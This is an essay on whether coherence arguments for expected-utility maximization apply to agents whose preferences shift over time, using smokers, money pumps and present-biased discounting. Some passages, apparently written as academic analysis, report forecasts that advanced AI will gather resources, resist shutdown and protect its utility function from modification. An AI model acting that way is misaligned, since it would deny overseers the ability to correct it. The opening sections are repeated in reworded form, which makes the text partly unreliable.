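# Do coherence arguments apply to agents with time-inconsistent or compulsive drives?

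## What coherence arguments claim, and which agents put them in doubt

A coherence argument is an attempt to show that an agent whose choices fail some standard of consistency will lose things it values. The version that matters for artificial intelligence uses expected-utility maximization as the standard. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility according to one fixed utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. According to this argument, any other agent can lose things it values, and capable agents will not put up with such losses, so capable agents, including advanced AI systems, will end up choosing as expected-utility maximizers do. Economists have built on this picture of rational choice since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in the 1940s, but its use to predict how machines will behave is much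 more recent.

Suppose a smoker pays $60 on Sunday evening for a course of nicotine patches. On Wednesday, with the patches still unopened and having learned nothing new about tobacco, the same person pays $12 for a packet of cigarettes. The smoker ends the week $60 poorer than if they had never bought the patches, but otherwise no different, and may well buy another course next Sunday. This looks like the kind of loss that coherence arguments describe, but the smoker's preferences may not break any rule on either day. A cleverer smoker might also leave their wallet at home on Wednesdays instead of becoming an expected-utility maximizer. Whether the argument covers such a person depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

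### The argument as a forecast about AI

The arithmetic behind the standard is simple. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, which measure how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*, let *s* run over the possible states of the world, let Cr(*s*) be the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and let U(*s*, *a*) be the utility of what *a* leads to in that state. Then:

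EU(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s*, of Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

The usual claim is only that an AI system will choose as if it did this calculation, whether or not it actually does.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the argument to AI in a conference talk. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, defines a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. Animals have such flaws too. Omohundro recalls a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution removes such a flaw only if the situation that exposes it keeps coming up, and birds had not repeatedly encountered car bumpers. A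 machine able to rewrite itself could search for its vulnerabilities in advance and would have an incentive to remove them. Omohundro claims as a theorem that a system with no vulnerabilities left must behave as a rational economic agent. A follow-up paper, Omohundro (2008), adds that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification.

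Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the same point in terms of dominated strategies, which are courses of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky applies this to AI partly by considering what observers can detect. If a machine is much more capable than the people watching it, they will not catch it taking an obvious, self-inflicted loss, so it will look coherent to them however it works internally.

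With the details taken out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will choose as expected-utility maximizers do.

Bales adds the premise that knowing this about an AI system helps to predict what it will do, without which the argument would be of no use. Advocates usually take that premise for granted. They expect such systems to gather resources, resist shutdown and be goal-directed, meaning that they reliably act to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. The reasoning is still current. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one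 reason to model agents as utility maximizers.

### Four axioms and a money pump

The mathematics comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem has four axioms about an agent's preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
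- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A beats B, and some gamble with a high enough chance of C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, the preference survives when both come diluted with the same chance of some third prospect.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

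The standard argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955. An academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. An extra $500 doesn't make up for dropping one rank, so the academic prefers A to B and B to C. But an extra $1,000 does make up for dropping two ranks, so the academic prefers C to A. The academic therefore pays the dean a $20 bribe to move from A to C, another $20 to move from C to B, and another $20 to move from B back to A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

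An academic who knew the dean's whole plan beforehand would avoid being exploited. The academic would foresee wanting to make the last trade, from B back to A, so accepting the second trade would mean ending up with A after paying three bribes. Keeping C is better than that, so the academic would stop after the first trade, with a contract preferred to A.

Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean announces that the academic may pay $20 now to keep A, with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses that too, the last choice will be between C and A. The academic reasons backwards from that last choice, where they would take C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B when it was offered. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and the academic prefers A less $20 to B. Foresight thus leads the academic to pay $20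 for a contract they already have and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

The repaired pump is a good argument against cyclic preferences, I think most readers would grant, but it does have assumptions.

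## What coherence arguments claim, and which agents put them in doubt

A coherence argument is an attempt to show that an agent whose choices fail some standard of consistency will lose things it values. In the version that matters for artificial intelligence, the standard is expected-utility maximization. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, according to one fixed utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. According to the argument, agents who choose in any other way can lose things they value, and capable agents will not tolerate such losses. The argument's conclusion is that capable agents, including advanced AI systems, will end up choosing as expected-utility maximizers do. Economists have built on this account of rational choice since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern presented it in the 1940s, but people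 began using it to predict the behavior of machines much more recently.

Suppose a smoker pays $60 on Sunday for a course of nicotine patches, then on Wednesday leaves the patches unopened and pays $12 for a packet of cigarettes, having learned nothing new about tobacco in between. The smoker is $60 worse off than if they had never bought the patches, and may well buy another course next Sunday. This looks like the kind of loss that coherence arguments describe, but it isn't obvious that the smoker's preferences break any rule on either day. Nor is it obvious that a cleverer smoker would become an expected-utility maximizer rather than, for example, leave their wallet at home on Wednesdays to avoid buying cigarettes. Whether coherence arguments apply to such a person depends on what the arguments assume, and the assumptions are easy to miss.

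### The argument as a forecast about AI

The arithmetic behind the standard is simple. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, which measure how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*, let *s* run over the possible states of the world, let Cr(*s*) be the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and let U(*s*, *a*) be the utility of what *a* leads to in that state. Then:

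EU(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s*, of Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

The usual claim is that an AI system's choices will look as if it did this sum, whether or not it does.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the argument to AI in a conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He defines a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources without benefiting it from its own perspective. For example, a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles. Omohundro also describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Evolution removes such a flaw only if the situation that exposes it keeps coming up, and birds had not repeatedly faced shiny bumpers. A machine that can rewrite itself could look for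 its vulnerabilities in advance and would have an incentive to remove them. Omohundro claims as a theorem that a system without vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. A follow-up paper, Omohundro (2008), adds that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, puts the same idea in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Part of Yudkowsky's argument about AI is that people watching a much more capable machine will not catch it in an obvious self-inflicted loss, so it will look coherent to them whatever goes on inside it.

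Without the illustrations, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will choose as expected-utility maximizers do.

Bales adds the premise that knowing this about an AI system helps to predict what it will do, without which the argument would be of no use. Advocates usually take that premise for granted and expect systems to be goal-directed, meaning that they reliably act to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances, and to gather resources and resist shutdown. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that aims to recruit mathematicians to the field, still gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents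 that behave like utility maximizers.

### Four axioms and a money pump

The mathematics of coherence arguments comes from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about an agent's preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
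- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A beats B, and some gamble with a high enough chance of C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, the preference survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third prospect.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

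The standard argument for why an agent should obey the axioms is a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. An academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for dropping one rank, but prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 does make up for dropping two. The dean hints at a bribe, and the academic pays $20 to move from A to C, $20 to move from C to B, and $20 to move from B to A. The academic now holds the original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

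An academic who knew the dean's whole plan beforehand would escape it. Once at B, the academic would find the trade back to A attractive, so moving from C to B means ending up with A and having paid three bribes. C is better than that, so the academic moves to C and stops there, with a contract they prefer to A.

Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the dean announces that the academic may pay $20 now and keep A, with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the academic refuses B as well, the final choice will be between C and A. The academic reasons backwards, starting from the final choice, which would be C. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since B is better than C, the academic would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B, and A less $20 is still better than B. So the academic pays $20 to keep a contract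 that three refusals would have kept for free. Foresight doesn't protect the academic here, because looking ahead is what leads the academic to pay.

This is a strong case against cyclic preferences, but it depends on several assumptions. The academic must prefer A to B enough to pay something for it. At each choice, the academic must consider only what still lies ahead, rather than stick to an earlier plan. Getting contract A after passing up the chance to have it for nothing must count as the same outcome as getting contract A. The academic's preferences must also stay the same from the first offer to the last, as Gustafsson assumes in all these problems.

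### What the theorem leaves out

Discussions of AI often conflate the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with the money pump. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast on the forum LessWrong, says the theorem demonstrates that any decision process outside the expected-utility form is exploitable. This is a misreading, because the theorem is a representation theorem, which links a set of conditions on preferences to the existence of a utility function that describes them. It doesn't involve trades, an exploiter or losses.

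In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, found the same gap in the other results that writers on AI cite. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are representation theorems too. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, do involve exploitation, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does mention dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point in a footnote to his own essay, where he calls its demonstrations "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

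The missing theorem does not make the argument wrong, but it leaves money pumps as the only support for the first premise, and they support some axioms better than others. Bales finds no money pump for Continuity. The nearest thing is an agent who would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This behaviour is peculiar, but it does not guarantee a loss. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump for Completeness by following a simple policy about which options to refuse, and Gustafsson's pumps for the remaining axioms all presuppose Completeness.

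### One moment and a whole week

The smoker raises a different difficulty, because the axioms constrain only an agent's preference ordering at a given moment, not how that ordering changes over time.

Suppose that on Sunday the smoker assigns a utility of 10 to a smoke-free Wednesday and 4 to a Wednesday with cigarettes, and that by Wednesday these values have swapped. A dollar is worth 0.05 on both days. On Sunday the smoker buys patches for $60, giving up 3 units of utility for an expected gain of 6. On Wednesday the smoker buys cigarettes for $12, giving up 0.6 units for a gain of 6. Each day's preferences come from a utility function and therefore satisfy all four axioms. Yet the smoker ends up smoking and spending $72, even though both days' preferences rank that below smoking and spending only $12, which was possible without the patches.

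Bales gives a political example of the same thing. One government prefers X to Y, its successor prefers Y to Z, and the government after that prefers Z to X. Each government's own preferences may be consistent, but an outsider who deals with them in turn can still lead the country back to where it started.

An agent can therefore be coherent at every moment without being coherent over time. The axioms yield one fixed utility function for a whole life only if we also assume that preferences don't change, and the theorem does not establish that. A defender can reply that losses like the smoker's are a reason for preferences to stay fixed. That is a fair reply, but it is a new argument, and it is open to the same objection from foresight as the dean's original scheme, because a smoker who foresaw what would happen on Wednesday could have avoided losing the $60 without any change of preference.

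It would be a mistake to count every costly reversal as a change of preference. Yudkowsky's pump for Independence produces a very similar ledger. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function *u* allows both. The first preference requires

*u*($1m) > 0.9 *u*($5m) + 0.1 *u*($0)

and halving both sides and adding 0.5 *u*($0) gives

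0.5 *u*($1m) + 0.5 *u*($0) > 0.45 *u*($5m) + 0.55 *u*($0)

which contradicts the other preference. Now put a switch in front of such a person, set to the certain million. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets nothing or gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. The coin falls the right way, the certain million is suddenly within reach, and the person pays another penny to move the switch back. That looks like the smoker's week, but this person's preferences between prospects never changed. The coin fell, and the person learned how it fell. The flaw was there in a single ordering before anyone tossed anything. The smoker pays in both directions with no coin.

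### A utility function for any behaviour

The smoker might still count as coherent if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps the smoker values a whole week with a resolution on Sunday and a relapse on Wednesday. A single utility function over such weeks would fit everything the smoker did.

Any agent's behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function, and Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct one. An agent's policy is the rule that fixes its action after every possible history. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then collects 1 at every step, and any other policy collects less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly. For a smoker who relapses, the action "buy a packet" scores 1 after the history "patches on Sunday, craving on Wednesday". A creature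 that only twitches also maximizes its own U perfectly. That example appears in Katja Grace's reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), which disputes what the construction implies for AI but does not dispute the construction itself.

Shah assumes a world in which each action has a known result. The theorem has content in general because most of its axioms concern gambles, but in a world without gambles it requires little more than a transitive ranking of histories. Anyone can build such a ranking by placing whatever the agent did at the top. However, writing down a utility function this way requires already knowing everything the agent will do, and the function rules out no behavior. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a utility function over histories that fits a machine whether the machine will gather resources or resist shutdown,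 which is the question the arguments were meant to answer.

The requirement again rules out some behavior once someone fixes what counts as an outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes tests of this kind for language models. One of them relies on Afriat's theorem, by which a record of purchases at known prices fits some utility function if and only if the purchases never contradict one another in a certain way. A shopper fails this test by buying basket X when Y was affordable and, on another day, buying Y when X would have cost less. The contradiction disappears if "X on a rainy Tuesday" counts as a separate good from X on the other day. Gustafsson prevents this by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. For describing smokers and machines, it is enough to restrict outcomes to ordinary ones such as cigarettes smoked,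 money spent and years of health, with dates attached if needed, and to exclude the agent's own record of what it chose. No fixed function over ordinary outcomes fits the smoker of Sunday and Wednesday, because the smoker's ranking of the same Wednesday outcomes reverses between the two days.

Andrews stresses that the coherence axioms do not restrict which objective an agent has, so an agent that satisfies all of them may still have a terrible one.

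### Changing one's mind and acting against it

The smoker's purchases are compatible with quite different states of mind, and coherence arguments bear on them differently.

If a smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, but on Wednesday sincerely thinks a cigarette is worth it and the resolution was a mistake, the smoker may have time-inconsistent preferences. These are preferences between the same dated outcomes that change as time passes, without new information. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and wine at night is not time-inconsistent, because the outcomes differ and the person may hold the same view of both all day. Someone who gives up on a picnic after reading the forecast is not time-inconsistent either, because the forecast is new information.

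Or perhaps on Wednesday the smoker thinks it would be better not to smoke, but lights up anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The smoker's judgement need not have changed since Sunday, but it does not determine what the smoker does.

A compulsive drive is a tendency to act in ways the agent judges to be worse, either at the time or in calm reflection. Akrasia often occurs without such a drive, as when someone who rarely drinks has one glass too many at a wedding. A drive can also operate without akrasia, as when a craving distorts a smoker's judgement while it lasts and the smoker condemns the act only afterwards. The smoker's preferences will then look time-inconsistent as well, so the categories overlap, and a record of purchases will not distinguish between them.

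This is a problem for the phrase "by its own lights". Bales, like many writers who want to predict AI systems' behavior rather than describe their mental states, treats a preference as a disposition to choose. On that definition akrasia cannot occur, because a smoker who chose a cigarette must have preferred it. To describe the akratic smoker's act as a loss, we have to assume that the agent has an evaluation its choices can fail to follow, and find evidence for that evaluation in something other than its choices.

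### Three questions to put to an agent

Coherence arguments are most doubtful for agents whose motives shift or conflict, such as planners who give extra weight to the present and addicts, though some economists model addicts as fully consistent. Language models also belong in this group. Tak and colleagues (2026), whose results Andrews summarizes, tested language models against the four axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when the models used additional reasoning.

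1. Can someone, or the agent's own circumstances, lead it into a dominated outcome, worse by its own lights than another it could have had?
2. Can one utility function over ordinary outcomes describe what it does?
3. Would it change itself if it could?

In Omohundro's version of the coherence argument, an agent that no single utility function describes is open to loss, and an agent open to loss will want to repair itself until a single utility function does describe it. The smoker is a partial exception, because a smoker with enough foresight keeps the $60 even though their preferences still change from day to day.

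An agent that loses resources because of its preferences may also have reason not to repair them. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that has the chance to design its successor. A transitive successor must drop one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A in place of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it will regard this as spending resources to make things worse. By its own preferences, it therefore has a reason to leave the flaw in place, even though the flaw exposes it to money pumps. The smoker would gladly delete the craving on Sunday, but on Wednesday might prefer to delete the resolution.

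## The present-biased planner

A smoker who buys patches on Sunday and cigarettes on Wednesday may be following the same rule on both days. Suppose the rule is to count whatever happens today at full value and everything later at half. On Sunday, the pleasure of Wednesday's cigarettes and the harm they do are both in the future, so both count at half and the harm outweighs the pleasure. On Wednesday, the pleasure counts in full while the harm still counts at half, so the pleasure can outweigh the harm. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that, among rules that discount the future based only on delay, every kind except exponential discounting can lead people to abandon their own plans. Exponential discounting reduces value by the same proportion for each additional day of delay.

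### Why only exponential discounting keeps its plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who must spread the consumption of a fixed stock over a period of time. The person chooses the plan that looks best today and may reconsider it later. Their tastes and means turn out just as they foresaw. Strotz asked whether the person would still carry out the plan.

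Whether a person keeps to a plan depends on why some dates count for less than others. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If that day matters because it is a birthday, it matters as much in June as in August, and the person has no reason to change the plan. If the champagne counts for less because it is far away, its weight changes as the day approaches. Let λ(*d*) be the weight the person gives to utility that is *d* days away, with λ(0) = 1. Strotz used continuous time and the calculus of variations, but whole days are enough to show the reasoning.

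1. On day 0, the best plan spreads consumption so that moving a little of it from one day to another gains nothing. For any two future days *s* and *t*, λ(*s*) times the utility of a little extra on day *s* must equal λ(*t*) times the utility of a little extra on day *t*.
2. How the plan divides consumption between those days therefore depends on the ratio λ(*t*)/λ(*s*), which works like an exchange rate.
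3. By day *r*, both days are *r* days nearer, and the exchange rate is λ(*t* − *r*)/λ(*s* − *r*). The person confirms the old plan only if this equals the old rate.
4. The rates must match for every choice of days, including *s* = *r*, the day on which the person reconsiders. Since λ(0) = 1, this gives λ(*t*) = λ(*r*) × λ(*t* − *r*).
5. So λ(2) = λ(1)², λ(3) = λ(1)³, and in general λ(*t*) = *k*^*t*, where *k* is the weight on tomorrow.

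This is exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay removes the same proportion of value. The converse also holds: anyone who discounts exponentially keeps to their plans. If the weights are *k*^*t*, moving forward *r* days divides every remaining weight by the same number, *k*^*r*, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. A person who doesn't discount at all has *k* = 1 and keeps to their plans too.

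The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to one day's preferences at a time, so they give no reason to prefer exponential discounting to other kinds. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose best plan keeps changing, as long as the person takes those future changes into account.

### The swap and the swap back

The simplest model of a planner who fails Strotz's test is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow βδ, the day after βδ², and so on. Here δ is an ordinary daily discount factor, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything after today by the same factor. If β = 1, the discounting is exponential. If β is smaller, the agent has present bias, which means it gives the present more weight than steady discounting would. The weight on a two-day delay is then βδ², whereas Strotz's condition requires the square of the one-day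 weight, β²δ². Economists took the model from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. Psychologists more often use a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + *kd*), in which impatience fades gradually as the delay *d* grows.

An agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 is due to receive 60 units of utility on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to replace this with 100 units on day 11, for a fee of 1 unit.

- On day 0, keeping the 60 is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, and swapping is worth 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49. The agent swaps.
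- On day 10, the trader offers the 60 back for another 1. Waiting for the 100 is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and swapping back is worth 60 − 1 = 59. The agent swaps back.

The agent ends with 58 but would have had 60 if it had refused both offers. It is 1 worse off on day 0, 1 worse off on day 10, and no better off on any other day, so it has followed a dominated strategy. The trader could have charged much more, because the agent would pay anything below 20 on day 0 and anything below 10 on day 10. Together, the two fees could take almost half of the 60.

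The agent's preferences were transitive on both days but, as with the smoker, no fixed utility function over dated outcomes describes both swaps.

### What foresight is worth

The agent in this example is naive, meaning it doesn't foresee its change of preference. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it. On day 0 it works out that it would pay to swap back on day 10, so paying for the first swap would get it 0.5 × 59 − 1 = 28.5, less than the 30 it already has. It refuses the first swap and collects 60.

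The sophisticated agent would still like the 100 and would pay to make sure of getting it. Precommitment means removing or penalizing one's own future options so that one carries out a present plan. Suppose a lock that rules out swapping back costs 5. After both fees, the 100 is worth 0.5 × 100 − 6 = 44 on day 0, so the agent buys the lock. A resolute agent, which carries out its original plan regardless of what it later prefers, doesn't need the lock.

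| Agent | Day 0 | Day 10 | Total received, less fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays 1 for the 100 | Pays 1 for the 60 | 58 |
| Sophisticated, no lock for sale | Refuses to swap | Takes the 60 | 60 |
| Sophisticated, lock for sale at 5 | Pays 1 for the 100 and 5 for the lock | Cannot swap back | 94 |
| Resolute | Pays 1 for the 100 | Refuses to swap back | 99 |

Strotz saw many everyday examples of people committing themselves in advance. People put money into Christmas savings clubs that paid poor rates of return, and Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, though he could have used the interest he lost by waiting. He thought people would use such devices far more if the future were certain. Because it is uncertain, they will also give something up to keep their options open. A person who can't commit in advance can still use what Strotz called consistent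 planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

The agent that buys the lock pays 5 more than the resolute agent and gets nothing extra for it. If the resolute course was available to it, buying the lock is dominated, and the fee is the kind of loss that coherence arguments need. But on day 0 the sophisticated agent knows that it will swap back without a lock, so nothing it can do that day for a fee of 1 will get it the 100. Strotz would not have advised it to be resolute. He argued that it isn't rational to obey an old plan merely because it once looked best. Some philosophers think that being able to settle a question now and act on the answer later is part of being a rational agent. If they are right, the agent pays the fee because it lacks an ability it ought to have.

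### Four Saturdays at the cinema

Foresight protected the agent from the trader, but it can also make a present-biased agent worse off. The standard demonstration is O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which models a person who must do something exactly once and decides in each period whether to do it now. According to the lecture notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), the person always takes the action that is best given their current preferences and how they expect to behave in future. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in those expectations.

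In one example, a cinema shows four films on successive Saturdays: a mediocre one worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. A person who goes every week has to miss one of them to write a report due within four weeks. Without present bias, they would miss the mediocre film. In the first week, a naive person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, so they put the report off. They do the same in the second week, when they compare 5 with half of 8, and in the third, when they compare 8 with half of 13. They then have to write the report in the fourth week and miss the Depp film.

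A sophisticated person knows that if they reach the third week without having written the report, they will delay again and lose 13. In the second week they therefore compare losing 5 now with half of 13, and write the report. In the first week they know they will do this, so they delay once, because half of 5 is less than 3. They lose 5, rather than the 13 they would have lost without foresight.

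Suppose instead that the person can see only one of the four films. Without present bias, they would wait for the film worth 13. The naive person plans to do this too, and waits through the first two weeks because half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. In the third week, the film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so they see that one.

The sophisticated person reasons backwards:

- In the third week they would take the 8 rather than wait for the 13.
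- In the second week, then, waiting would get them the 8, which counts as 4. They would take the 5.
- In the first week, then, waiting would get them the 5, which counts as 2.5. They take the 3.

So the person who understands themselves perfectly sees the mediocre film, although in the first week they would much rather wait for the 13, which is worth 6.5 to them even at half weight. No trader is involved. The 13 doesn't dominate the 3 date by date, because the 3 comes earlier. But in all four weeks the person judges the 13 better, even if their later selves count the film they have already seen at full value. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes the general result that when discounting is hyperbolic, there are plans a person would rank above the consistent plan at every stage of their life.

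O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people when an activity's costs are immediate, and only to sophisticated people when its rewards are immediate. Sophisticated people are harmed for the same reason that Gustafsson's academic paid a bribe to keep a contract already in hand. Both foresee what they would later choose, which leads them to settle for something worse now.

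### A pump that survives foresight

The sophisticated agent could escape the trader because the trader would offer to swap back only if the agent had accepted the first swap. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) describes a pump without this weakness. On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, when Wednesday is only a day away, she will value it at 0.2.

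On Monday someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. The 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts, and now expects 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. On Tuesday someone offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. The 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts. She ends up with 50 units on each day, but would have had 60 on each if she had declined both trades.

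Ahmed points out that she would accept both offers even if she foresaw them. She will take Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses on Monday, she will end up with 70 and 20, which she values at 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. If she accepts, she will end up with 50 and 50, which she values at 90. So she does best by accepting, unless she can bind herself to refuse on Tuesday.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives a money pump of the same design for cyclic preferences. Stopping after the first trade would have saved Gustafsson's academic from the dean's original scheme. In Hedden's pump, it doesn't prevent the later offers, because they arrive whatever the person does.

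Ahmed uses the pump against a well-known defence of discounting. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about one's distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and traits connect a person to it. Ahmed replies that these connections fade at different rates. Suppose Alice loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day, and both matter equally. Delaying a benefit from tomorrow to the day after then multiplies its value by 0.68, and delaying it by another day multiplies that value by 0.72. Each kind of connection fades exponentially, but their average does not, so anyone who discounts by the average is open to the pump. Ahmed notes that the same arithmetic applies to a mind that averages the valuations of a patient system and an impatient one.

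An agent can discount non-exponentially and still avoid the pump if she attaches fixed weights to dates. Suppose Alice gives well-being on day *n* of her life the weight 1/(1 + *n*), and never changes these weights. On day 0, putting something off from day 1 to day 2 reduces its value by a third, but putting it off from day 8 to day 9 reduces it by only a tenth, so her discounting isn't exponential. On day 7, the delay from day 8 to day 9 still reduces the value by a tenth, so she never reverses a preference and nobody can pump her. Alice grows more patient as she gets older. Ahmed finds this hard to justify, since it is unclear why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. That may be a good objection to her weights, but it doesn't show that she is incoherent, because a single fixed utility function over dated outcomes describes everything she does.

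### Whether people reverse

The pump therefore works only if a person's weights aren't exponential and the person applies the same weights afresh each day. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, argues that researchers have mostly tested only for the first and assumed the second. Following the economist Yoram Halevy, Callender separates three conditions.

- Stationarity: on a given day, a person's choice between two dated rewards depends only on the rewards and the gap between the dates, not on how far off they both are.
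- Invariance: a person makes the same choice between rewards at the same distances, whatever today's date.
- Consistency: a person's choice between two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Studies commonly find that people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. This violates stationarity. But the person stated both preferences at the same time, so they haven't reversed anything, and if they still want to wait when the year is up, no one can exploit them. They are bound to reverse only if their preferences also satisfy time invariance.

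Experiments that question the same people again later have had mixed results. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens, Berber Kramer and Lisette Swart, in which 43.4% of subjects violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. More subjects violated invariance than either of the other conditions. Those who changed their choices without violating stationarity were more likely to be short of cash after unexpected falls in income, which is a change in circumstances rather than just the passing of time.

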